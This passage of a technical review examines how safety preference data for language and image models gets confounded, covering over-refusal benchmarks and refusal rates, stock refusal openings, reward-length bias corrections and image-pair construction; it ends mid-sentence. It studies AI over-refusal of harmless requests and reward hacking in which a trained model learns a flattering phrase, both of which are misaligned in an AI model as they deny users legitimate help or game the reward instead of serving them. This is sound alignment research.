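| Model | OR-Bench hard set answered, before → after | OKTest answered, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 26% → 66% | 76% → 92% |
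| Llama-2-13B | 20% → 59% | 72% → 94% |
| Gemma-7B | 62% → 58% | 64% → 75% |

Some training prompts came from a separate part of OR-Bench's hard set, but none came from OKTest, another set of harmless prompts with alarming words. Safety scores on JailbreakBench stayed the same or rose. There was no run without the 100 risky-sounding prompts, so the table doesn't show how much of the improvement came from them.

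Llama-2-7B still refused a third of the hard set. Chen and colleagues reduced this to 23% by changing the training method. They found the ten main directions of the harmful prompts' gradients and removed those directions from the updates on risky-sounding harmless prompts. They also trained the model to represent the two kinds of prompt differently.

### The opening words of a refusal

The wording of the refusals affects over-refusal too. Kim and Kim took 256 harmful prompts with safe answers and had Llama-3.3-70B rewrite the answers. Most of the originals began with a stock refusal and then gave reasons. Each new version moved the refusal, removed it, or removed the reasons, and otherwise stayed as close as possible to the original wording. Kim and Kim then fine-tuned four base models on each version, along with the same 1,024 Alpaca examples.

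These are the shares of prompts that Llama-3.1-8B answered. XSTest and OKTest supply the harmless prompts, while AdvBench and MaliciousInstruct supply the harmful ones.

| Safe answers in training | XSTest | OKTest | AdvBench | MaliciousInstruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal, then reasons | 39% | 41% | 2% | 2% |
| Refusal only | 48% | 44% | 3% | 2% |
| Reasons, then refusal | 60% | 54% | 2% | 4% |
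| Reasons only | 71% | 60% | 2% | 6% |
| Reasons only, generic | 66% | 60% | 3% | 2% |
| Reasons only, naming the request | 80% | 72% | 4% | 5% |

With the stock refusal removed, the share of harmless prompts answered rose by about 20 to 30 percentage points. Reasons specific to the request, such as "counterfeiting money is illegal", worked better than generic ones. Compliance with harmful prompts rose by a few points at most. The ordering was similar in the other three models and with up to 2,048 safety examples.

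Length doesn't explain the result. When Kim and Kim cut the reasons to one sentence, about the length of a bare refusal, models trained on them still answered many more harmless prompts than models trained on bare refusals.

Starting every safety example with the same opening makes a model answer fewer prompts, even if the opening contains no refusal. Putting "Thank you for asking!" before the reasons in every safety example cut the share of XSTest prompts answered from 71% to 44%. The share was 39% when the examples used a single refusal phrase and 55% when they used 15 different ones. This is plausibly because the model learns to choose the opening from a few alarming words in the prompt, and once it has written the opening, it continues with the rest of the refusal.

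Another experiment supports the idea that single words can trigger refusals. Kim and Kim added the stock refusal only to training prompts that contained one chosen word. When the word was "shoot", the share of harmless "shoot" questions answered fell from 88% to 72%, while the share for other topics mostly stayed the same. With "steal", it fell from 64% to 52%. With "money", it fell from 60% to 36%, but it also fell to 42% when the refusals were attached to any of the other words, so most of that drop was not specific to the word. Each percentage is based on only 50 questions.

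Safety classifiers can take a similar shortcut, as Feng and colleagues found with refusal wording.

*When Safety Becomes An Outlier* (Zhang, Abdullah and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation for the effect of stock phrases. The researchers trained one model to answer harmful prompts with a fixed refusal and another to answer them with an unrelated fixed sentence. Within about 100 steps, both models learned to reproduce their text almost perfectly, including on new harmful prompts. Learning a stock refusal therefore resembles memorizing an arbitrary string and doesn't require the model to work out what is wrong with each request.

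Their over-refusal results conflict with Kim and Kim's. Models trained on natural, request-specific answers refused XSTest's harmless prompts about as often as models trained on fixed refusals. The natural answers came from chat models told to analyze why a request was harmful, and some may still have contained refusals, whereas Kim and Kim removed the refusal phrases.

The *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026), on a small language model trained partly with DPO, gives the most direct evidence from preference pairs. Its developers first used refusals written by people as the chosen answers and the model's own replies as the rejected ones. This inflated the refusal rate and made the model forget other skills. Both side effects disappeared when they prompted the model to write the refusals itself. This agrees with the earlier evidence for taking both answers from one model, although the developers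 attribute the side effects to the human-written refusals being improbable text for their model.

These results suggest that the refusal in the wifi pair should name the request, give the reason before declining, and open differently from other refusals. Dropping the refusal might reduce over-refusal further, but a user should be able to tell the model is withholding something. If the dataset already has many stock openings, ties like the apology ones described earlier can help offset them.

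### Four prompts from one template

The most careful prompt design here comes from a study of how models represent refusals. Son, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, built sets of four prompts on the same topic and in the same format. A model should decline one prompt because nobody could know the answer and another because answering would be unsafe. Each has a control, a minimally edited version that the model should answer. Their template "How can I find the phone number for [target]?" could be filled in like this:

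| | Should decline | Should answer |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | a company that doesn't exist | a large airline |
| Safety | a stranger who has moved to avoid me | my local library |

The team used 20 topics, including cybersecurity and access to personal data. Automated checks left 384 pairs of prompts that a model should decline. After adding controls and checking them, the team had 269 complete sets. They kept the 213 sets in which all six of their models declined both prompts in the original pair and answered both controls.

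That last filter suits a study of how refusal works, but it is wrong for training data because it removes every control that the model wrongly refuses, and the model has the most to learn from those prompts. Xue and colleagues' check has a milder form of this problem, because it discards harmless rewrites that GPT-4o won't answer.

Son and colleagues also tried to show that the similarity between the two kinds of refusal didn't come from their shared templates. They reasoned that if it did, the controls should be at least as similar to each other as the refusal prompts were. The controls were more similar (0.938 against 0.898 in one Llama model), so this test didn't rule out the templates. A better test is to subtract each control from its refusal prompt, which removes most of the template's contribution. The remaining differences for knowledge and safety still pointed in similar directions,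 with a cosine similarity of 0.70 to 0.79.

The overlap gives developers a reason to include both kinds. A simple classifier trained to recognize safety refusals from the models' internal activity also separated knowledge refusals from their controls 80% to 86% of the time. A classifier trained on knowledge refusals separated safety refusals from their controls only 58% to 63% of the time. Training on safety refusals might therefore also make a model more likely to say it doesn't know, and answerable factual questions would help detect or prevent that.

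### Judging the answer instead of the request

Developers can also change what counts as a safe answer. OpenAI's older models learned to decide from the prompt whether to comply or refuse, and small changes in wording could reverse the decision. Yuan and colleagues asked o3 for the same details of a pyrotechnic firing circuit in two ways. It supplied the numbers when the request read like an engineering problem, but refused in one line when the request began with "Tell me how to light a pyrogen at a distance".

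Safe-completion training instead scores the answer, using the product of helpfulness and safety described earlier. A needless refusal scores close to zero because it is unhelpful, so the reward directly discourages over-refusal. The reward applies only to prompts in the training set, so the set still needs harmless questions about sensitive topics.

In the controlled comparison described earlier, safe-completion training also cut by a third the share of answers that outside reviewers called clearly unsafe. On 620 prompts related to biological risks, safety was equal and helpfulness was about half a point higher on the four-point scale.

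The differences were larger between o3 and GPT-5, which was trained to give safe completions. Reviewers rated 90% of GPT-5's answers safe, against 85% of o3's, and found GPT-5 more helpful in 56% of comparisons and o3 more helpful in 32%. On the biology prompts, 14.7% of GPT-5's unsafe answers posed a moderate or high risk of harm, compared with 42.7% of o3's. But GPT-5 was also a newer and more capable model, so these differences can't all be attributed to the training method.

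OpenAI still uses this approach. In the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the main safety measure is the share of answers that don't violate policy, whether or not they are refusals. The company reports a "Pareto improvement" over GPT-5.6 and GPT-5.5, meaning that GPT-6 Astra handles harmful requests more safely without becoming less helpful on legitimate ones. It is also less likely to add excessive or judgmental caveats, an improvement that a count of refusals would not show. The model differs from its predecessors in many other ways, so these results don't isolate the effect of safe completions.

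Zhang and colleagues built something similar from preference pairs. For each prompt, they sampled 50 answers from the model in training and scored each for helpfulness (r) and harm (c), where a negative c means the answer is safe. The chosen answer is the safe one with the lowest r × c. A useful safe answer with r = 2 and c = −3 scores −6, so it is preferred to a curt refusal with r = −1 and c = −4, which scores +4.

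The rejected answer is normally the most harmful one. If none is harmful, an unhelpful answer is rejected instead, which produces a pair that most safety datasets lack, in which a useful safe answer is preferred over a curt safe one. The formula has a flaw when every safe answer is unhelpful. Both r and c are then negative, so the lowest product can belong to the least clearly safe answer. A developer should skip such prompts or write a better answer.

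Zhang and colleagues compared these pairs with human-labeled ones for 10,000 prompts from the PKU data. The table shows how often the models gave harmful answers after DPO, and again after further training on ordinary instructions.

| Model | After DPO, human-labeled → new pairs | After further training, human-labeled → new pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral | 0.1% → 0.2% | 75.4% → 71.3% |
| Alpaca | 66.3% → 58.1% | 86.8% → 84.4% |
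| Vicuna | 7.6% → 3.5% | 48.5% → 45.8% |

The new pairs made two of the three models safer after DPO, and all three gave slightly fewer harmful answers after the further training. But the pairs didn't consistently make safety last longer. With them, Mistral lost less of its safety in the further training, while Alpaca and Vicuna started from a safer level and lost more. After DPO, the models' answers to ordinary prompts overlapped slightly less with reference answers, by one or two points on a standard measure. The team tested over-refusal only after supervised fine-tuning, so it is unknown whether the new pairs reduce it.

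### How often current models over-refuse

On developers' own tests, leading models now refuse very few harmless requests. *Section 8*, part of an outside summary of Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos Preview, lists over-refusal rates of 0.06% for Mythos Preview, 0.41% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 0.71% for Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic later reported "very low rates of over-refusal" for Claude Fable 5, and it described Claude Opus 5's rate as among the lowest of any recent model.

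These rates aren't comparable with those on OR-Bench's hard set, whose prompts were selected because models tend to refuse them. A model can also get a low rate by refusing less in general. Mythos Preview responded harmlessly to 97.84% of harmful requests, compared with 99.27% for Opus 4.6. Almost all of the gap came from questions about illegal and controlled substances, where Mythos Preview failed more than 25% of the time and Opus 4.6 less than 5%. Developers should therefore measure refusals of harmless requests and harmful responses separately for each topic.

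Classifiers outside the model block some requests regardless of what the model learned. Anthropic runs separate classifiers alongside Claude Fable 5.1 and says they will continue to block some harmless uses out of caution. Better preference pairs can't fix these blocks, so a test of the training data should use the model without a classifier. OpenAI, by contrast, trained GPT-6 Astra itself to refuse more broadly for users flagged as high risk.

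### Building the prompt set

The basic unit is a harmful prompt paired with the closest harmless prompt a person can write. The two should share their opening, main nouns and verbs, and rough length.

| Harmful prompt | Harmless counterpart | Best answer to the harmful prompt | Best answer to the harmless prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| How do I get into my neighbor's wifi without the password? | How do I get into my own wifi without the password? | Explains that this invades the neighbor's privacy, declines, and suggests a guest password or phone hotspot | Numbered steps for finding or resetting the password |
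| How do I open the office filing cabinet and take my coworker's file? | How do I open the office filing cabinet now that I've lost my key? | Explains that the file is private, declines, and says how to request one's own file | Suggests asking for the spare key, ordering one by the lock number or calling a locksmith |
| How do I kill my neighbor's python without getting caught? | How do I kill a Python process without losing my work? | Names the harm to the animal, declines, and suggests calling animal control if the snake is loose | Explains how to save, find the process and stop it |

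To turn these prompts into training data, a developer can take the following steps:

1. Make two preference pairs from each row. For the harmful prompt, the safe answer beats one with working instructions. For the harmless prompt, the full answer beats a refusal. Refusing then wins and loses equally often on each topic.
2. Have people check that the counterparts are harmless. A language model may reject the very prompts that the set needs.
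3. Avoid marking harmless prompts with words like "legally". The model could learn that the word makes any request acceptable. Adding some harmful requests that claim to be legal would help prevent this.
4. Add prompts that deserve a partial answer, such as a question about how car thieves work. The chosen answer gives an overview and leaves out working details, and it should beat both a full set of instructions and a refusal.
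5. Train a simple classifier to predict from the prompt's words whether refusing wins, then read the words it relies on most. "Neighbor's" may be unavoidable in a small set, but harmless prompts about helping a neighbor can balance it.
6. Keep ordinary prompts on unrelated topics in the mixture, so that the model also learns to answer questions far from any harm.

None of these studies establishes the best proportions. One harmless counterpart for each harmful prompt is a reasonable start, with more for any topic where the trained model still refuses harmless questions.

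## Safety pairs for image models

Developers can also train image generators on preference pairs. Each pair has two images for the same prompt, with the safer one marked as chosen. The nuisance attributes are visual, such as lighting, composition, level of detail and how closely the image follows the prompt. If the safe images are usually plainer, the model could learn to make all its images plainer, even when the prompt is harmless.

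### How preference training works for diffusion models

A diffusion model makes an image by starting from random noise and removing a little of it at a time, guided by the prompt. Developers train the model by adding a known amount of noise to an image and having the network predict that noise. The error, E, is the squared difference between the predicted noise and the added noise.

DPO needs the probability of each answer, which is hard to compute for a whole image, so the error stands in for it. Each denoising step draws a slightly cleaner image from a normal distribution centered on the network's prediction. Under a normal distribution, the log-probability of an outcome falls in proportion to its squared distance from the center, so a smaller error means a more probable image. The DPO loss then becomes

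loss = −log σ( β[E_ref(chosen) − E(chosen)] − β[E_ref(rejected) − E(rejected)] )

Here E_ref is the starting model's error. The error covers the whole image, so a difference in the sky counts as much per pixel as a difference in a weapon, and the sky usually covers more pixels.

The loss also depends only on the gap between the two images' errors. Suppose both errors start at 0.20. If the chosen image's error falls to 0.18 and the other rises to 0.22, the gap is 0.04. If they rise to 0.25 and 0.29, the gap is still 0.04, but the model has become worse at producing both images. Fu, Wang and colleagues (2025) saw this with ordinary preference data in *Diffusion-SDPO*. Both errors rose during training while the gap grew, and in long runs the images developed oversaturated colors and odd textures.

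Their remedy limits the influence of the rejected image. Let g_c and g_r be the gradients of the two errors, and λ the weight on the rejected image. A small training step of size η changes the chosen image's error by about

−η ( ‖g_c‖² − λ g_c·g_r )

When g_c·g_r is positive, the error doesn't rise as long as λ is at most ‖g_c‖² / (g_c·g_r). Five automatic scorers rated images from a model trained with a low-compute approximation of this limit above those from plain DPO in 68% of comparisons on average. Image quality can therefore suffer in preference training even without confounded pairs, so a loss of quality after safety training doesn't show that such pairs caused it.

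### What AlignGuard holds equal

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *AlignGuard*, applied DPO to safety in Stable Diffusion, a family of open image models. The models are old now, but the way the team built its pairs is still a useful example:

1. A language model wrote short captions for unsafe scenes, based on a list of 723 harmful concepts.
2. A language model rewrote each caption to remove the harm. This gave 15,690 pairs of captions for training.
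3. The image model that was going to be trained drew an image from each caption.
4. Training preferred the safe image to the unsafe one under both the unsafe caption and the safe caption, by minimizing the sum of the two DPO losses.

Both images in a pair come from the same model, so winners and losers don't differ in source. Their captions are also meant to stay close in meaning, but the rewriting instruction asks for a "very positive statement" and allows the result to be the opposite of the original, so a lot can change. In an invented example, the unsafe caption is "Two men wound each other with swords in a castle courtyard at dusk."

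| | Unsafe image | Possible "very positive" image | Closer safe image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scene | sword fight | friends at a picnic | fencing practice |
| Harm | wounds and blood | none | none |
| Composition | two men face to face | six people around a blanket | the same two men, face to face |
| Light | dusk | bright sun | dusk |
| Detail | stonework and armor | plain grass and sky | stonework and fencing gear |
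| Match to the unsafe caption | close | almost none | everything except the wounds |

Under the unsafe caption, the winning image normally follows the caption less closely. Liu and colleagues recognized that this could teach the model to ignore prompts, so they added the comparison under the safe caption, where the winner is also the better match. But the same image wins both comparisons. If safe images tend to be brighter and simpler, the brighter, simpler image will tend to win under both captions. To offset this, the dataset would need other pairs, such as ones in which a dark, detailed, harmless image beats a bright one that matches the caption less closely.

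The team also tried other images as winners for unsafe captions. The table shows how often automatic detectors flagged images made from unsafe prompts, and two quality scores for images made from ordinary captions. FID measures how far the statistics of a set of images are from those of real photos, so lower is better. CLIPScore measures how well an image matches its caption overall, so higher is better.

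| Winning image | Flagged as unsafe | FID | CLIPScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safety training | 51% | 69.8 | 33.5 |
| Black frame | 21% | 85.4 | 31.2 |
| Unsafe image with a warning sign on top | 16% | 70.0 | 33.1 |
| Safe image, unsafe captions only | 16% | 74.8 | 30.8 |
| Safe image, both captions | 7% | 71.0 | 32.3 |

The black frame comes closest to the problem this report is about, since it is safe but has no quality. Training on it worsened FID on ordinary captions the most. But a black frame differs from the unsafe image in every pixel, and the resulting model was also less safe than the one trained on real safe images. The comparison therefore doesn't isolate the effect of quality.

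The last two rows are more informative. When the safe image was preferred only for captions it didn't fit, CLIPScore on ordinary captions fell by 2.7 points. Adding pairs in which the safe image was the better fit recovered more than half of that loss and also made the model safer. This suggests that the link between safety and poor fidelity caused some of the loss, although extra training on harmless captions might have helped anyway.

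The warning sign hardly affected quality. If it covered only part of the image, the rest was identical in both images and couldn't become associated with winning. Alternatively, this model may have changed less, since it was also less safe.

### Later observations of simplified images

Lee, Yoon and Kang (2026), in *SPOT*, compared AlignGuard with their own method and found that AlignGuard's images were simplified. Some prompts about violence produced pictures of notebooks, and some about self-harm produced simple, cartoon-like illustrations. A safe model has to depart from such prompts to some extent, but several images for ordinary captions also looked simplified, which is more worrying. In their measurements, safety training raised FID on ordinary captions from 32.3 to 38.8 for Stable Diffusion 1.5 and from 32.4 to 40.0 for the larger SDXL.

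SPOT is a competing method, and the remarks about style are based on a few example images. The remarks are what we would expect if AlignGuard's safe training images were simpler than its unsafe ones, but they don't prove that confounded pairs were the cause. The problem that Fu and colleagues found in DPO itself could also reduce detail. Measuring the level of detail in AlignGuard's training images would be a useful first check.

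SPOT also ties safety to mood. It rewrites risky prompts before they reach the image model, and its instructions require a bright, cheerful scene suitable for young children, even if this changes the original atmosphere. SPOT left 97.7% of ordinary captions unchanged, and it doesn't train the image model, so the model can't learn this link. But a developer who used images made from SPOT's rewritten prompts as the winners in preference pairs would build the link into the data.

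### What ordinary quality scores miss

Yousaf, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Illusion of High Utility in Safety Alignment of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* that FID and CLIPScore miss much of the damage from safety training. They tested eight safety methods on Stable Diffusion 1.4 using TIFA, a benchmark that checks an image against its prompt one fact at a time. For "three golden retrievers", the questions might be what animals are in the picture and how many there are. TIFA has 4,081 prompts and 25,829 questions, and a vision-language model answers the questions from the generated images.

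The table shows some of the results. Attack success is the average share of adversarial or unsafe prompts that produced sexual images.

| Method | Attack success | FID (lower is better) | CLIPScore | TIFA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safety training | 67.6% | 17.2 | 26.5 | 76.3 |
| DES | 1.0% | 16.2 | 25.5 | 71.6 |
| RECE | 18.1% | 17.5 | 26.0 | 74.8 |
| STEREO | 2.5% | 21.7 | 24.6 | 69.9 |
| MACE | 7.4% | 24.9 | 23.8 | 62.6 |
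| SAGE (the team's own) | 1.2% | 15.9 | 26.4 | 75.4 |

DES is the best example of the illusion. Its FID was better than the original model's and its CLIPScore fell by just one point, but its TIFA score fell by 4.7 points. On TIFA's food questions, its score fell from 84.1 to 71.1. Its average on GenEval, another test of details such as the number and color of objects, fell from 60.8 to 56.7.

CLIPScore was less misleading than the paper's title suggests. It ranked the original model, the eight existing methods and SAGE in the same order as TIFA, except for one tie. But a serious loss looks small on its scale. Its scores also barely varied between subjects, so they didn't show that DES did especially badly on food. FID can't detect this kind of error because it doesn't compare images with their prompts.

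None of the eight methods trains on preference pairs, so these results concern measurement rather than confounding. In a separate test on Stable Diffusion 2.1, however, Yousaf and colleagues found that AlignGuard lowered the TIFA score from 79.1 to 75.9. The score fell most on questions about activities, from 72.3 to 66.9, and rose slightly on counting. AlignGuard's developers had measured only a small drop in CLIPScore on the same model, from 35.0 to 34.1.

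SAGE shows that much of the drop in TIFA score was avoidable. DES changes how the model represents prompts, and the paper found that this moved harmless prompts closer together and changed which ones were neighbors. SAGE adds two terms to the DES loss function to prevent this. It recovered 3.8 of the 4.7 lost TIFA points, while attack success rose only from 1.0% to 1.2%.

### Two images that differ in one region

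The most direct way to control composition and lighting is to make the two images identical except where they need to differ. In *Di3PO*, Reddy, Malhi and colleagues (2026) did this to teach image models to spell. They used Google's Imagen 3 to generate a wide picture with two panels that had the same background, one showing a correctly spelled word and the other a misspelling. They then cut the picture in half to get a preference pair, and used another model to check that the backgrounds matched and the words differed.

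This works because DPO normally adds the same noise to both images. Where the images are identical, the model's prediction errors are nearly identical and mostly cancel in the loss, so the update comes mostly from the region that differs. The errors don't cancel exactly because the network uses the whole image to predict the noise at each point.

The team trained SDXL on 300 such pairs and compared it with a version trained by DPO on pairs with different backgrounds. The word error rate is the number of word errors divided by the number of words requested.

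| Training | Word error rate |
|---|---|
| None | 0.72 |
| DPO, different backgrounds | 0.74 |
| DPO, matching backgrounds | 0.65 |

Only the matched pairs improved spelling. The experiment didn't test safety, or whether the unmatched pairs had taught the model to prefer certain backgrounds.

For safety, one panel could show a man in a crowd holding a gun and the other the same man holding an umbrella. There are three difficulties. First, Reddy and colleagues always used the left panel as the winner, so any regular difference between left and right, such as the direction of the light, would also predict the winner. Assigning the safe image to a random side fixes this. Second, the image generator may refuse to draw the unsafe panel. Third, harm isn't always confined to one region of the image. A knife that is harmless in a kitchen scene is threatening in an argument, and changing the argument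 may mean changing faces, posture and distance.

### Editing in both directions

Another way to get closely matched images is to edit an existing one, but image editors can leave traces such as smooth patches or unnatural edges. If a developer always starts with an unsafe image and edits out the harm, only the safe images will have these traces. In a dataset of 100 such pairs where every edit leaves a visible trace, a model could identify all 100 safe images from the traces alone.

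| Direction of editing | Safe images with traces | Unsafe images with traces | How well traces predict safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| All unsafe to safe | 100 | 0 | perfectly |
| All safe to unsafe | 0 | 100 | perfectly, in reverse |
| 50 in each direction | 50 | 50 | no better than chance |

In the first two cases, a model could tell safe images from unsafe ones without recognizing what is in them.

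In *ContraSafe-VL*, Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) edited in both directions to avoid this. Their dataset is for vision-language models, which read an image and answer in text. It includes 10,115 pairs of images. Both images in a pair go with the same question, but only one makes it unsafe. For example, one question asks how to configure attachments for shooting a group of people from far away. This is about photography if the image shows camera lenses, but it is a request for help with a mass shooting if the image shows a rifle.

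To build the pairs, a large open-weight model wrote questions that seemed harmless on their own, planned the edits and checked the results. The team avoided commercial models because those might refuse the work. Three other models then rated every question with each image, and the team kept a pair only if the majority rated one version safe and the other unsafe.

Training uses an ordinary DPO loss on pairs of answers, plus a second loss that compares the same answer under two images:

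loss = −log σ( β[r(answer; matching image) − r(answer; other image)] )

Here r is the log-ratio from DPO. For a refusal, the matching image is the rifle, so training makes the refusal more likely with the rifle than with the lenses. It makes a helpful answer about photography more likely with the lenses. Both sides of the comparison contain the same text, so a general preference for short or apologetic answers cancels out. That preference does not cancel out in the ordinary DPO part, so its answers still need the checks described earlier.

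After this training, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model gave harmless answers to an average of 96.9% of unsafe questions across eight benchmarks, up from 71.5%. It refused 6.3% of harmless questions that came with sensitive images. Training without the image pairs gave a worse balance between safety and over-refusal. Replacing the contrasting image with a random crop of the matching one also worsened the balance, so the change in content evidently mattered. In each of the three models the team trained, average scores on three general tests changed by less than one point.

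Wu and colleagues didn't compare two-directional editing with one-directional editing, so the case for its benefit rests on their reasoning. It also requires that the edits be split about evenly between the two directions and leave similar traces in both. With 80 edits in one direction and 20 in the other, traces would still predict safety 80% of the time. Removing a gun might leave a smooth patch, while adding one might leave a sharp outline, and a model could learn to tell them apart. One solution is to run both images through the editor, much as the double rewrite does for text. The developer would edit the gun out, then edit it back in, and pair the two edited images.

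The same approach should work for image generators, whose winning images could otherwise teach them to reproduce the traces.

### An experiment that would test the link directly

None of these studies varies the quality of the safe images while holding their safety fixed. AlignGuard's comparison of winning images comes closest, but the resulting models differed in safety as well as quality.

For a direct test, researchers could start with about 2,000 pairs of safe and unsafe images that differ in one region. They would make a poor version of every image, with less texture, flatter colors and one harmless object from the prompt missing. They should leave the harmful region untouched, because blurring a wound would also make the image safer. Human raters would confirm that each poor version is exactly as safe as the original. The researchers would then train the same model on each of five datasets.

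| Dataset | Winning image | Losing image |
|---|---|---|
| Matched, good | safe, good | unsafe, good |
| Matched, poor | safe, poor | unsafe, poor |
| Confounded | safe, poor | unsafe, good |
| Reversed | safe, good | unsafe, poor |
| Balanced | half from "confounded", half from "reversed" | half from each |

The main measure would be quality on harmless prompts, judged with TIFA's questions and by people who compare images without knowing which model made them. Some prompts should be close to the training topics, such as a chef with a knife, and others far from them, such as a birthday cake.

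If confounding lowers quality, the model trained on confounded pairs should produce worse images than both models trained on matched pairs. The matched, poor dataset is necessary because training on poor winning images might lower quality even when the losing images are just as poor. Comparing the model trained on matched, good pairs with the original model would show how much DPO lowers quality without confounding. The balanced dataset would show whether mixing the pairs is enough to prevent the loss of quality caused by confounding.

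The researchers also need to compare models that are equally safe. They could save many checkpoints of each model during training, compare those that produce unsafe images at the same rate, and repeat the whole experiment with several random seeds.

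## Correcting the reward, and testing the trained model

Sometimes a developer can't change the pairs, for instance because another company trained the reward model and kept its data private, but can still correct the objective or the reward. Most of these corrections target length in general chat, where longer answers tend to win. None of the experiments in this section uses safe answers of poor quality.

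### Charging for length

The simplest correction subtracts a fixed price for every token:

corrected reward = r(x, y) − α · L(y)

Here x is the prompt, y is the answer, L(y) is its length and α is the price. In reinforcement learning, the developer applies the correction before the chatbot trains on the score. In DPO, the same penalty becomes an extra term in the loss, a method called R-DPO:

loss = −log σ( gap + α[L(chosen) − L(rejected)] )

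The gap is the difference between the two DPO rewards. The extra term already accounts for part of each win, so training pushes the model less toward learning that part.

For refusal data, α must be negative because the winners are usually shorter. In the invented dataset where the shorter answer won 80% of pairs, an offset of 1.39 in favor of the shorter answer would account for the whole effect of length, and the trained weight on shortness would be zero. A positive α, the usual choice for chat, would strengthen the preference for short answers.

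*Disentangling Length Bias in Preference Learning via Response-Conditioned Modeling* (Cai, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) tested R-DPO on four models. Compared with ordinary DPO, R-DPO raised win rates by 0.1 to 6.9 percentage points. Answers became 10% to 13% shorter in two models but 7% to 13% longer in the other two. *Debiasing Online Preference Learning via Preference Feature Preservation* (2025) reports that length penalties and R-DPO reduced length only slightly.

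A fixed per-token penalty assumes that each extra token affects the reward equally, regardless of the prompt or the length of the answer so far. A mixture of safety and helpfulness pairs breaks this assumption because one kind of pair can need a length penalty while the other needs a bonus. The reweighting that taught a reward model to favor refusals failed for a similar reason.

### A separate output for length, or a fitted curve

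Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *ODIN*, gave the reward model two outputs, r_Q for quality and r_L for length. The ordinary ranking loss uses their sum, and a second loss separates them:

length loss = |corr(r_Q, L)| − corr(r_L, L)

Lowering this loss pushes the correlation between r_Q and length toward zero and makes r_L correlate strongly with length. A third term keeps the weights of the two outputs at right angles. After training, the developer discards r_L and uses only r_Q.

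The rank correlation between reward and length fell from 0.42 to 0.01, while accuracy on test pairs fell only from 70.1% to 69.2%. But when the rejected answer was longer, accuracy rose only from 39.3% to 45.4%. Together with the other accuracy figures, this implies that the longer answer got the higher score in about 73% of pairs, down from 78%, whereas people preferred it in 66%. A correlation near zero across all answers therefore doesn't rule out a preference for the longer answer within a pair.

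*ODIN* measures only straight-line correlation during training. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* replaces the straight line with a learned curve, in three stages:

1. Train an ordinary reward model r, including its length bias.
2. Train a small network that sees only an answer's length. Its output, r̂, should correlate with r as strongly as possible.
3. Continue training r on the pairs, but add |corr(r, r̂)| to its loss. Update the two networks in turn, eight steps at a time.

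The fitted curve rose steadily up to about 100 tokens, then flattened and sometimes dipped. A fixed penalty per token would therefore have subtracted more reward from long answers than their length had added.

The paper compares four reward models based on Qwen2.5-7B. The last column follows from the accuracies and the share of test pairs in which people preferred the longer answer (58%).

| Reward model | Accuracy, chosen answer longer | Accuracy, rejected answer longer | Longer answer scores higher |
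|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 80.7% | 56.9% | 65% |
| Length penalty | 79.8% | 59.0% | 63% |
| Two outputs (*ODIN*) | 78.6% | 59.5% | 63% |
| Fitted curve | 73.6% | 65.7% | 57% |

Only the fitted curve brought the model close to the human rate. A chatbot trained by DPO on that reward model's labels averaged 174 tokens per answer, compared with 254 for the ordinary one. Its length-corrected win rate rose from 58.6% to 62.2%.

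The method treats the whole relation between reward and length as bias, which the paper acknowledges may be wrong. The curve also does not depend on the prompt, so it would average the opposite patterns in safety and helpfulness data.

Developers can apply a similar correction to a finished reward model. *Post-hoc Reward Calibration* (2024) estimates the effect of length from a batch of scored answers and subtracts it from the scores, without retraining.

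### Why zero correlation can be the wrong target

Forcing the reward to be uncorrelated with length can create a length bias in a model that had none. Suppose 80% of safe answers are short, 80% of unsafe answers are long, and the two groups are equally large. If safe answers are scored +1 and unsafe ones −1, and long answers +1 and short ones −1, the correlation between safety and length is −0.6.

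A perfect safety reward equals the safety score, so it also has a correlation of −0.6 with length. To bring that to zero, training could turn it into

reward = safety + 0.6 × length

This reward prefers the longer of two equally safe answers by 1.2 points, for no reason except length. It would encourage padding.

*One Bias After Another* (2026) uses a better target, which is that length should not affect the reward when *correctness* is held fixed. To pursue it, the paper removes a direction that tracks length from the reward model's internal representation. For safety data, the equivalent target is that length should not affect the reward when safety and usefulness are held fixed.

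One form of causal regularization comes close to this. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Reward Hacking*, sort answers into bins by a nuisance attribute and penalize differences between the bins:

loss = ordinary reward-model loss + λ × sum of MMD(P_m, P_m′) over pairs of bins

P_m is the distribution of rewards in bin m, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) measures how far apart two distributions are. The unconditional version compares all answers at once, so it can cause the problem in the example. The conditional version compares chosen answers only with chosen ones and rejected answers only with rejected ones. If the safer answer is always chosen, the conditional version mostly compares safe answers with other safe answers.

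The team tested both penalties on factual questions in which the user suggests an answer. They put "Yes, you are right" at the start of the chosen answer in 80% of pairs and of the rejected answer in the other 20%. After reinforcement learning with an ordinary reward model, all 50 sampled answers contained the phrase for 92.7% of test prompts. The unconditional penalty reduced that share to 62.6%, and the conditional one reduced it to 19.8%.

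In a test with biased restaurant reviews, the conditional penalty made the model much better at judging whether a review was positive. With film reviews, however, it lowered accuracy from about 74% to 61% on reviews without the concept tied to positive labels, and to 58% on reviews with it. The unconditional penalty raised accuracy on the same film reviews to about 88%.

Equal distributions are also necessary but not sufficient for a reward that ignores the attribute. A reward model could raise the scores of some long answers and lower those of others by the same amount, and the distributions would still match. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) tries to get closer to such a reward by splitting the model's internal representation into two parts. One part predicts the preference, and adversarial training removes information about the reward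 from the other.

### Stating the length in the prompt

Cai and colleagues took a different approach after they replaced every prompt in a test set with the words "empty prompt" and found that their reward models still picked the chosen answer 58% to 65% of the time. With the real prompts, the figure was 56% to 64%. The models' choices evidently depended little on the prompts.

The response-conditioned Bradley-Terry model (Rc-BT) keeps the answer fixed and changes the prompt. For example, the chosen answer might have 130 words and the rejected one 200.

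- Add "Answer in 80 words or less" to the prompt. The chosen answer breaks this limit, so it should score higher under the original prompt.
- Add "Answer in 250 words or less" to the prompt. The rejected answer meets this limit, so it should score higher under the new prompt.

The loss on these comparisons is

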